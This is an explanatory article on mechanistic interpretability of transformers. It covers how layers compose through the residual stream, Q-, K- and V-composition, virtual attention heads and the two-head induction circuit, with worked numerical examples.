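# Composition across layers in small transformers, and whether it carries over to larger models

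## How transformer layers pass information to one another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including those underlying assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A transformer language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these probabilities with a stack of layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Each layer performs the same kinds of operation, but with its own learned numbers, called weights.

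A stack of layers allows two kinds of computation. A later layer can build on an intermediate result from an earlier layer, which researchers call composition. Or each layer can make its own contribution to the answer, and the model adds the contributions up. The architecture does not determine which one a trained model uses. Finding out is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

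### From a sentence to a prediction

A good next word for the unfinished sentence "Please keep this in" is "mind". The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary, which can be whole words or fragments. This example assumes that each of the four words is one token.

The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, $W_E$, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. Much of the standard description of what follows comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), where most of the small models used vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At this stage the vector for "in" contains no information about "keep". A model that stopped here could only predict which words tend to follow "in", and would probably favour "the".

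The vectors now enter the first layer, which has two parts. The first part, attention, consists of several heads that move information between positions. At the position of "in", each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including that one, and the weights add up to one. The head then copies a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If a head puts most of its weight on "keep", information about "keep" arrives at the position of "in".

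The second part is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a new vector, typically four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function to each number in it. A second matrix then brings the result back to the original length. For instance, if the current word is "in" and "keep" came earlier, an MLP at "in" could combine these two facts into a signal for the idiom.

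After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "in" by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and if the model predicts well, "mind" gets a high one.

### The residual stream

Attention and MLP blocks do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, if $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as layer $\ell$ receives it, the layer computes:

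$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Applying these two lines repeatedly, from the first layer up, gives:

$$h_{\ell} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right)$$

The residual stream at any depth is the original embedding, $h_0$, plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP blocks. The terms of this sum are not necessarily independent. For example, the attention term for layer 5 is computed from $h_4$, which already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 4.

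The order inside a layer matters too. In the standard layer, the MLP acts on a vector that already includes the output of that layer's attention. Some texts use a shorter equation in which attention and the MLP both act on the same incoming vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this version but labels it schematic. Taken literally, it would mean that the MLP does not receive the attention output from its own layer.

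Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Components "read" from it and "write" to it through matrix multiplication. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative, so layer 20 can read what layer 2 wrote even if no layer in between used it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) relies on this property to explain how later heads recover information that the model stored at one token many layers earlier.

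A layer does not necessarily use what earlier layers wrote. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can easily write to and read from separate parts of the space and never interact. To estimate whether two components interact, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix with which the earlier one writes by the matrix with which the later one reads. They call the product "virtual weights" because it acts like a direct connection between two layers, even if they are far apart. Inspecting the stream itself is harder because so many components share it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLPs in the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons (the individual numbers inside an MLP) as the stream has dimensions.

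These equations leave out layer normalization, which rescales the stream each time a component reads it. Most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that depends on the whole vector. Because of this factor, how strongly a later layer receives one contribution varies somewhat with everything else in the stream.

### Heads in the same layer work side by side

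All heads in a layer start from the same version of the residual stream. Each head computes its own output, and the layer adds these outputs together. Most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer. The heads' independence is harder to see in the original 2017 description of the transformer, which joins their results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two calculations are equivalent, because the matrix can be split into one block per head.

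Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them receives another's output. Suppose one head at "in" fetches information about "keep". Another head in that layer cannot use this information to determine where it attends, because both heads read the stream before either writes to it. The MLP in the same layer can use it, and so can heads in later layers.

Any computation in which one head depends on another head's result therefore takes at least two attention layers. In an attention-only model, the number of layers sets a hard limit on how many such steps can run in sequence in a single pass. A wider layer with more heads does not raise that limit.

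### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head does two separable jobs, each with its own weights. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it copies from there and what it writes.

For the first job, the head turns the vector at the current position into a query and the vector at each available position into a key. It scores each pair by multiplying query and key together. If $x_i$ is the vector at the current position and $x_j$ the vector at a possible source, the score is:

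$$\mathrm{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}$$

Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $A_{ij}$. For the second job, the head computes a value from each source vector, mixes the values according to the weights, and writes the result back into the stream:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Each formula contains two matrices that always appear together, so researchers multiply them and treat the product as one matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ or $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The table gives the shapes, and the sizes in a model with a 768-dimensional stream and 64-dimensional heads.

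| Matrix | Shape | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d_{\mathrm{head}} \times d_{\mathrm{model}}$ | 64 × 768 | Read a query, key or value from the stream |
| $W_O$ | $d_{\mathrm{model}} \times d_{\mathrm{head}}$ | 768 × 64 | Write the result back |
| $W_{QK}$ | $d_{\mathrm{model}} \times d_{\mathrm{model}}$ | 768 × 768 | Where to look |
| $W_{OV}$ | $d_{\mathrm{model}} \times d_{\mathrm{model}}$ | 768 × 768 | What to copy |

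The two combined matrices are large but have low rank. Information passing through them is squeezed into 64 numbers, so a head can deal with only a small part of the stream at a time.

In a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, the vectors $x$ are just token embeddings, so both circuits can be expressed directly in terms of tokens by multiplying in the embedding and unembedding matrices. For example, one entry of $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ gives how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and one entry of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives how much attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind". With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix contains about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched such matrices for large entries and found patterns they call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, a current token and a predicted next token, such as "keep … in mind".

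The separation of the two jobs also explains a characteristic mistake. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because its OV circuit receives only the source token, "keep", and not the current word, "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind in their one-layer models.

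From the second layer on, the token tables no longer fully describe what a head does, because the vectors it receives also include the outputs of heads in earlier layers. Those outputs can feed its query, key or value, so both which positions it attends to and what it copies from them may depend on earlier layers.

### What counts as a circuit

The word "circuit" also has an older, broader meaning than its use for the two halves of a head. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for an image-recognition network, defining a circuit as a set of features (directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons) and the weighted connections between them. In one example, simple line and curve detectors feed a more complex curve detector in a later layer.

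Work on language models extended the term "circuit" to larger parts. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes can be heads, MLPs or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds the practical test that preserving only the circuit should recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. The result depends on what researchers do to the rest of the model, so the definition requires them to specify the procedure.

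When studying composition, the edges of a circuit matter at least as much as its nodes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that a list of components cannot distinguish between circuits that contain the same parts but connect them differently. For example, if a behaviour needs one head in layer 1 and another in layer 2, the list of heads is the same whether the second head uses the first head's output or both contribute directly and independently to the answer.

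Heads and layers may also not be the right parts to divide a network into. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. They also cite work suggesting that some representations span several layers. A diagram of connected heads can therefore be useful and still miss the network's most important divisions.

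### Why researchers begin with one or two layers

Elhage and colleagues limited their 2021 study to models with at most two layers and no MLPs, partly because large models are complex and partly because attention is easier to handle mathematically. If researchers run an attention-only model once, record every head's attention weights, and hold those weights fixed in a second run, the model becomes a linear function of its input tokens. They can then multiply its matrices together and inspect the result. An MLP's nonlinear function prevents this, and the team had made much less progress in interpreting MLP neurons.

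Comparing very small models also helps isolate what composition adds. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which. One attention layer adds skip-trigrams. With a second attention layer, one head can use another's result for the first time. Elhage and colleagues observe that without composition, a two-layer model would amount to a one-layer model with extra heads, so composition is the likely explanation for anything a two-layer model can do that one-layer models cannot. They found such an ability in induction heads, which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text.

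*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies this approach to the task of working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. In an attention-only model, the residual stream contains only the embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads, so researchers can account for everything in it.

Elhage and colleagues, however, called the omission of MLPs a major weakness of their work. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads in full models interact with them. A mechanism found in a two-layer attention-only model shows what training can produce there, but determining whether larger models contain the same mechanism requires separate evidence.

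### A sequence of steps or a sum of contributions

A two-layer example makes the central question more precise. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, consider a model with one head per layer and ignore the attention weights, so that each head is just its OV matrix. If $x$ is the embedding and $W^1$ and $W^2$ are the OV matrices of the two heads, the logits are:

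$$W_U x + W_U W^1 x + W_U W^2 x + W_U W^2 W^1 x$$

The first term is the direct path from the input to the output. The next two each pass through one head, and they would be the same if both heads were in a single layer. Only the last term requires the second head to process the first head's output. Ferrando and colleagues relate this expansion to the older idea that networks with residual streams behave like an ensemble of shallow networks, one for each path.

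The expansion leaves out the attention weights, so it understates how much layers can depend on one another. In a real transformer, an earlier head can also change where a later one attends, and the fourth term does not include this effect. The expansion still shows why the architecture alone does not determine whether a stack of layers works as a sequence of dependent steps or as a sum of separate contributions. Every model of this form has all four paths, and training determines how much each one matters. The answer may therefore differ between models, and between behaviours of the same model.

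Whether later layers build on earlier ones also affects how researchers should measure what a component does. Since the final residual stream is a sum, they can multiply any head's output by $W_U$ to get its direct effect on the logits. If the layers mostly make separate contributions, this measure captures nearly everything the head does. But if later layers build on the head's output, the direct effect could be close to zero even for an essential head.

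## What composition across layers means

The four-path example shows how one head's output can pass through another, but it leaves out attention weights and MLPs. A more general test is whether a later layer's output would change if an earlier layer had written nothing. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) formulates this test for whole layers.

Let $h$ be the residual stream as layer $i$ receives it, and let $g_i(h)$ be everything that the layer's attention and MLP add to it. A later layer $j$ then receives $h + g_i(h)$ and adds $g_j(h + g_i(h))$. If the model skipped layer $i$, layer $j$ would receive $h$ and add $g_j(h)$. The dependence between the two layers is the difference:

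$$d_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

If $d_{ij}$ is zero, layer $j$ adds the same thing either way, so the two layers contribute in parallel even though one runs after the other. Otherwise, layer $j$'s output depends on layer $i$'s.

### The test in numbers

For example, a stream of only two numbers might start at $h = (2, 0)$. Layer $i$ computes the first number plus 1 and adds the result, 3, to the second number. The stream is now $(2, 3)$.

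Suppose layer $j$ multiplies the first number by 5 and adds the result to the first slot. It adds 10 whether or not layer $i$ does anything, so $d_{ij} = (0, 0)$. The model could run these layers in parallel and sum their outputs.

Now suppose layer $j$ instead applies a threshold, adding 10 to the first number if the second is greater than 1 and nothing otherwise. After layer $i$ the second number is 3, so layer $j$ adds 10, but without layer $i$ the second number is 0, so layer $j$ adds nothing. Therefore $d_{ij} = (10, 0)$, and layer $j$'s entire contribution depends on layer $i$.

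This result holds for one input. If the stream starts at $(-0.5, 0)$, layer $i$ writes 0.5, which is below the threshold, and layer $j$ adds nothing in either case. The difference is zero, even though layer $j$ still reads what layer $i$ wrote. Researchers therefore need to calculate $d_{ij}$ on many inputs before concluding that two layers are independent.

Kim and Lim also show that the same quantity comes out of four runs, one with both layers, one with each layer alone, and one with neither:

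$$d_{ij} = F^{\{i,j\}} - F^{\{i\}} - F^{\{j\}} + F^{\emptyset}$$

In the threshold example, this is $(12, 3) - (2, 3) - (2, 0) + (2, 0) = (10, 0)$. The subtraction removes the effect of each layer alone and leaves the effect that appears only when both are present. This form extends to three or more layers.

To compare layers that write vectors of different lengths, Kim and Lim divide the length of $d_{ij}$ by the length of what layer $j$ actually adds. The threshold example scores 1 and the parallel one scores 0. The score can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage. For example, a layer that would add 10 on its own but adds only 1 after layer $i$ scores 9.

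### Three ways for one head to feed another

The test can show that layer $j$ depends on layer $i$, but not how. For attention heads, Elhage and colleagues use path expansion. They write the model as a product of layers and multiply it out, which gives a sum with one term for each route through the network. Doing this for the logits gives the four terms in the expansion by Ferrando and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues also do it for the attention scores, where two further kinds of dependence appear.

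An earlier head's output can contribute to a later head's query, key or value. Each of these three kinds of composition could help a model continue the text "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Ann's city is" with "Rome", though a trained model might solve this differently.

In Q-composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's query. The word "is" alone would give a second-layer head little to search for. But if a first-layer head at "is" copies "Ann" from a few words back, the second-layer head can search for something connected with Ann.

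In K-composition, an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's key. A first-layer head could copy "Ann" from the start of the first sentence to the position of "Rome", and "Bob" to the position of "Oslo". A later head with a query for "Ann" could then attend to "Rome" rather than "Oslo".

In V-composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of the value, so it changes what the later head copies but not where it attends. Suppose a first-layer head has copied "Rome" to the full stop that follows. A second-layer head at "is" that attends to this full stop will copy "Rome" from it.

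*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives equivalent definitions in terms of subspaces. Composition occurs when a head's query, key or value matrix reads from a part of the stream that an earlier head has affected.

Q- and K-composition can sometimes serve the same purpose. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes two versions of a mechanism that finds what followed an earlier copy of the current token. With K-composition, a second-layer head uses the current token as its query and compares it with keys that contain the token before each position. With Q-composition, a first-layer head finds the earlier copy and puts that copy's position into the second-layer head's query.

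The three names apply only when a head feeds another head. A head can also feed an MLP, and an MLP can feed a head or another MLP. The difference $d_{ij}$ includes all of these.

### Virtual attention heads

When two heads compose through the value, the pair behaves like a single extra head. To see why, let $A^1$ and $A^2$ be the two heads' tables of attention weights, with a row for each current position and a column for each source. The first head reads from position $r$ and writes at position $s$. The second head then carries the result from $s$ to position $t$. The part of the second head's output that came through the first is:

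$$\sum_{s} A^2_{ts}\, W^2_{OV} \left( \sum_{r} A^1_{sr}\, W^1_{OV}\, x_r \right) = \sum_{r} (A^2 A^1)_{tr}\; W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}\, x_r$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the output of one head, with attention pattern $A^2 A^1$ and OV matrix $W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head.

In the sentence "Please keep this in", suppose the first head puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous word and 0.1 on the current one, while the second puts 0.8 on the previous word and 0.2 on the current one. At "in", the virtual head gives "keep" a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although neither real head at "in" attends to "keep". The virtual head gives "this" 0.26 and "in" 0.02, so the weights still add up to one.

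Elhage and colleagues often found heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. They suggest that virtual heads may already supply whatever is useful about that token. More abstract patterns, such as "the subject of" and "the previous clause", could combine in the same way. Two layers with 12 heads each contain 24 real heads but allow 144 possible virtual ones.

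Elhage and colleagues tested how much virtual heads contribute in a two-layer attention-only model, again with the attention patterns held fixed. In one run, every head copied only from the original token embeddings. In the next, second-layer heads could also copy what first-layer heads had written. This improved the model's predictions only slightly, so virtual heads contributed little. They speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which this experiment could not test. It also could not measure Q- and K-composition, because their effects were already present in the fixed patterns.

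### Why Q- and K-composition do not reduce to one head

Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern itself. Let $x_t$ and $x_s$ be the token embeddings at the current position and a possible source, and let $a_t$ and $a_s$ be what first-layer heads have added there. Leaving out the constant scaling, a second-layer head calculates this score:

$$(x_t + a_t)^{\top} W_{QK} (x_s + a_s) = x_t^{\top} W_{QK} x_s + a_t^{\top} W_{QK} x_s + x_t^{\top} W_{QK} a_s + a_t^{\top} W_{QK} a_s$$

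The first term compares the two tokens, as a first-layer head would. The second is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth uses both.

In a first-layer head, the score between two positions depends only on what is at those positions. The last three terms also depend on tokens at other positions. In the example about Ann, the fourth term lets a head attend from "is" to "Rome" because "Ann" occurred near both. This score can depend on up to four positions, two of which the head attends neither from nor to. No single QK matrix acting on the token embeddings can reproduce this dependence.

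Softmax adds a further complication because more attention to one source leaves less for the others. If the text had "Bob's city is" at the end, the head should switch from "Rome" to "Oslo". Multiplying two attention patterns cannot produce this switch, because the first head's output helps determine the second pattern. V-composition moves information that has already been moved once, so the result is still a movement of information. Elhage and colleagues point out that changing an attention pattern does not reduce to such a movement.

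The expansion has many terms, but the model may not use them all. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes this point about K-composition, which accounts for only one of several terms. For that term to determine where a head attends, the model's weights have to suppress the others.

### Two linear steps that one matrix could replace

A nonzero $d_{ij}$ does not establish composition. Suppose the stream is a single number $h$, layer $i$ adds $2h$, and layer $j$ adds three times whatever it receives. Starting from 1, layer $i$ brings the stream to 3, and layer $j$ adds 9, for a total of 12. Without layer $i$, layer $j$ would have added 3, so $d_{ij} = 6$. Yet a single layer that adds $11h$ would give the same total for every input. The same is true of any two linear layers acting on vectors, because the four paths through them add up to a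 single matrix.

The two-layer model still uses the first result to compute the second. If its behaviour depends on the path through both layers, it is reasonable to say that the model composes. But the example shows that it doesn't follow that the task requires two layers, which is a claim about every possible one-layer model.

Nonlinearity does not settle this either, because the earlier threshold example has a one-layer equivalent that adds 10 if the two numbers in the stream add up to more than 0. Virtual heads are a less clear case. One real head could have the OV matrix $W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}$, but it would also need to produce the attention pattern $A^2 A^1$ from its own input, which a first-layer head probably could not do for "the subject of the previous clause".

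### Normalization without information

Layer normalization can make a later layer's output depend on an earlier layer that provides no useful information. Suppose layer $j$ reads the first number in the stream and divides it by the length of the whole vector. For the state $(3, 0)$, the length is 3, so the layer writes 1. If an earlier layer adds $(0, 4)$, the state becomes $(3, 4)$, the length becomes 5, and layer $j$ writes 0.6. Its output falls by 0.4, even though the second number affects it only through the length. Adding $(0, -4)$ instead would have the same effect.

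This happens in real models. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how the rest of the model responded. One of their examples was a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Attention and MLPs run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalization comes after that head. Among the tokens where the head mattered most, replacing its output shortened the stream vector about 91% of the time. Normalization then divided by a smaller number and amplified what was left. If the correct token has a logit of 15, an amplification of 2% adds 0.3, which can offset a good part of the damage from losing a head. Across models, this effect made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as only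 a rough indication.

Later work suggests that language models can do without most of this rescaling. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the varying scale factor in GPT-2 models with a fixed average, one normalization step at a time, while continuing to train the models. On text filtered to resemble the training data, prediction loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best comparison models. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates of a head's direct effect that ignore changes in scale were off by about 49% of the effect's size, an error that disappeared once normalization was removed.

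However, rescaling sometimes serves a purpose. Earlier research had proposed that some GPT-2 neurons use the scale factor to control how confident a prediction is, and Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons were inactive once normalization was removed. A model can therefore pass a single number, the length of the vector, through normalization. To test whether an earlier write carries more than that, researchers can replace it with one of the same length but different content, as with $(0, -4)$ above.

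### Dependence before training

Layers depend on each other even in a network with random weights, because each one reads a stream that the previous ones have altered. Kim and Lim measured this dependence between neighbouring layers in five Pythia models. The average scaled dependence was between 0.30 and 0.43 before training and between 0.54 and 0.69 after.

An untrained model cannot do anything useful with language, so a score of 0.4 on its own is not evidence of a composed computation. The increase during training is more informative, but it could still include rescaling and linear effects. Kim and Lim therefore also subtracted $d_{ij}$ from the stream of each trained model and ran the remaining layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 6.6 to 14.5. Subtracting a random vector of the same length raised it by a factor of 2.1 to 3.5.

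This is good evidence that trained models rely on the joint effect of neighbouring layers. One weakness of the comparison is that later layers are probably more sensitive to the directions in which a layer normally writes than to random directions. The comparison also measures overall prediction and does not identify a specific behaviour that needs this joint effect.

### Conditions for composition

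Two conditions must hold in addition to a nonzero $d_{ij}$. First, the later layer must use information in the earlier layer's output. Changing the content of that output without changing its length should then change what the later layer writes. In the threshold example, replacing layer $i$'s 3 with −3 stops layer $j$ from adding 10, but replacing 4 with −4 in the normalization example has no effect on what the later layer writes.

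The second condition is that the behaviour needs this dependence. Suppose a model takes its answer from the first slot of the stream in the threshold example. Removing $d_{ij}$ changes that answer from 12 to 2. If the model takes its answer from the second slot, removing $d_{ij}$ doesn't change the answer, so the dependence exists but the behaviour doesn't need it. This condition is hard to test because other components may compensate for what researchers remove. Skipping a layer can also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that the model's response may then be misleading.

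Whether the dependence between layers is needed has to be judged separately for each behaviour. The same two layers may compose when the model completes a repeated phrase but contribute in parallel when it chooses a verb ending.

### Composition and iterative refinement

Layers that only refine a guess also depend on each other. If the correct value is 8, the current guess is 4, and each layer moves the guess halfway to the correct value, then layer $i$ adds 2 and layer $j$ adds 1. Without layer $i$, layer $j$ would have added 2. So $d_{ij} = -1$, and the scaled score is 1, as in the threshold example.

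Refinement and the threshold example differ in what layer $j$ receives from layer $i$. In refinement, layer $j$ receives a better version of the same guess, and it still does something useful if layer $i$ is missing. In the threshold example, layer $j$ receives an intermediate result that is not itself a guess at the answer, and it does nothing without that result.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical account of refinement for image-recognition networks that also have residual streams. If each block (their equivalent of a layer) makes only a small change, the effect on the final loss $\mathcal{L}$ is approximately a sum:

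$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{k=i}^{L-1} g_k(h_k) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k}$$

Each term is the block's output multiplied by the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training favours outputs that point the other way, and the team found that the blocks' outputs did so, most strongly in the later blocks. In networks without extra layers between their stages, the first few blocks changed the stream a great deal, and removing them ruined accuracy, while removing most later blocks had little effect. Refinement and the building of new intermediate results can therefore occur in the same network.

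The evidence for language models is similarly mixed. Rushing and Nanda describe heads in different layers that can perform the same task, with the later one taking over when the earlier one fails. They also found heads that output less when researchers add the head's own output to its input, as if its presence there meant the task was already done. Both findings fit refinement. But they also report informally that the model does not seem to make up for the loss of induction heads or the heads that supply them, which suggests that some steps have no substitute in later layers.

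### Composed tasks and composed computation

A correct answer to a two-part question does not show that the model worked it out in two steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on tasks of the form $g(f(x))$, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish. It looked for the intermediate answer $f(x)$ using the logit lens, which reads intermediate vectors as if they were final ones.

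In Llama 3 3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, even on questions that the model answered correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this kind of processing, in which no intermediate answer appears, "direct". The strength of the intermediate answer explained only about 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks.

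Direct processing in this sense can still involve composition across layers. A model might go from film to year without representing the director, but still need several layers that build on each other. A model can also compose layers on a task that does not seem to have two parts, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Researchers therefore have to establish the structure of the task and the structure of the computation separately.

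Whether models combine reusable subcircuits, meaning groups of components that serve several tasks, is also a separate question from whether their layers compose. Two subcircuits can work together by adding their outputs, with no dependence between layers, and two layers can compose in a way that the model uses for only one task.

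## Induction heads, the smallest composed circuit

If a text mentions "Mira Voss" and later "Mira", the next word is probably "Voss". The general rule is to predict B after A B … A. A transformer with only two attention layers can learn this rule and apply it even to pairs of tokens that never occurred together in its training data. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability to second-layer heads that they named induction heads. This ability is a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its prompt without changing its weights.

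An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to do this, and the simplest version of the circuit contains just these two heads.

### The mechanism, position by position

For example, a model receives the text "Mira Voss laughed because Mira", with one token per word and a start marker at position 0. It has to predict the token after the second "Mira", which is at position 5.

A head at position 5 that looked for earlier copies of its own token would attend to the first "Mira", at position 1. But the word to copy is at position 2, so position 2 has to contain the information that the previous token was "Mira".

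A previous-token head in the first layer supplies this. From every position it attends to the one before, copies the token there, and adds the copy to the stream. After the first layer, the stream at "Voss" is:

$$h_2 = x_{\text{Voss}} + W^1_{OV}\, x_{\text{Mira}}$$

The first layer writes a copy of the previous token at every position, whether or not that token recurs later. If the copy occupies different directions from the current token's embedding, later heads can read the two separately.

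In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 builds its query from the current token, "Mira". It builds its keys from the copies. Leaving out the constant scaling, the score for position $j$ is:

$$\mathrm{score}_{5,j} \approx x_5^{\top}\, W^2_{QK}\, W^1_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$$

The score compares the current token with the token at position $j-1$, so each key is in effect shifted by one place. The table uses a score of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise.

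| Position | Token | Copy written by the first layer | Score for the query "Mira" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | 0 |
| 1 | Mira | start marker | 0 |
| 2 | Voss | Mira | 4 |
| 3 | laughed | Voss | 0 |
| 4 | because | laughed | 0 |
| 5 | Mira | because | 0 |

Softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^4/(e^4+5)$, or about 92%. Elhage and colleagues trained models with a context size of 2,048 tokens. In a text that long, a single match would need a score of about 10 to get the same weight.

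Finally, the head's value matrix reads the "Voss" part of the stream at position 2, and the head writes $W^2_{OV}\, x_{\text{Voss}}$ at position 5. The unembedding matrix turns this into a higher logit for "Voss". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends mainly to the start marker and has almost no effect.

This is K-composition, and it meets both conditions for composition across layers. Replacing the copy of "Mira" at position 2 with a copy of another word would remove the match that leads the model to predict "Voss".

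### What a one-layer model learns instead

One-layer models also copy from the prompt. Elhage and colleagues classified 10 of the 12 heads in one such model as mainly copying heads. These heads attend from the current token to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and raise the probability of those tokens. The weights have to encode which tokens are plausible, so a one-layer head would copy "Voss" after "Mira" only if training had already linked the two.

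Some of these skip-trigrams come close to induction. The models' tokenizer encodes " Ralph", with a space in front, as one token, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works only for words whose fragments the model has learned to associate.

An induction head instead checks whether two tokens are the same, so it doesn't need statistics about which word tends to follow which. Theorists have since proved a version of the claim that one layer is not enough for this.

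### Testing the explanation in a two-layer model

In their two-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. Several second-layer heads stood out for their K-composition with one first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token. A later correction to their diagram added another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads.

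They then tested the behaviour on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such text. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one, which a table of skip-trigrams could not explain.

A head's behaviour does not reveal how its weights produce it, so the team also examined two products of weight matrices:

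$$M_{\text{match}} = W_E^{\top} W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} W_E \qquad M_{\text{copy}} = W_U W^2_{OV} W_E$$

$M_{\text{match}}$ gives the attention score for every pair of current token and copied predecessor. $M_{\text{copy}}$ shows how attending to each token changes every logit. If the explanation is right, $M_{\text{match}}$ should give high scores to pairs of identical tokens, and $M_{\text{copy}}$ should make each token raise its own logit.

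With a vocabulary of about 50,000, these matrices are too large to read entry by entry, so the team summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the matrix turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that the combination reinforces itself. Two matrices for a vocabulary of two tokens illustrate the difference:

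$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left favours identical tokens and has eigenvalues 4 and 2, while the matrix on the right favours the other token and has eigenvalues 4 and −2. Random matrices tend to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in the two-layer model, both matrices of every induction head had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues.

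Choosing these heads for their strong K-composition did not guarantee the result of this test, even though $M_{\text{match}}$ is the K-composition term. The team selected for the size of the interaction, which does not determine the sign of its eigenvalues. The two example matrices are equally large, since the squares of each one's entries add up to 20. The negative of the left-hand matrix is also the same size, but it has eigenvalues −4 and −2 and would steer a head away from matching tokens. Strong K-composition could have come with any of these patterns. The selection also did not involve $M_{\text{copy}}$.

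Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. For example, this matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-4\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Yet the first token lowers its own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the eigenvalues as strong evidence rather than a definition.

### The two-head circuit is a minimum

Real induction heads do more than this circuit describes. The essay *some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites experiments with causal scrubbing. This method replaces the activations that should not matter under a proposed explanation and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Even in a two-layer attention-only model, the induction heads used many paths besides the one through the previous-token head, and it was unclear what those other paths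 did. The essay still calls the two-head circuit probably the best short description of these heads.

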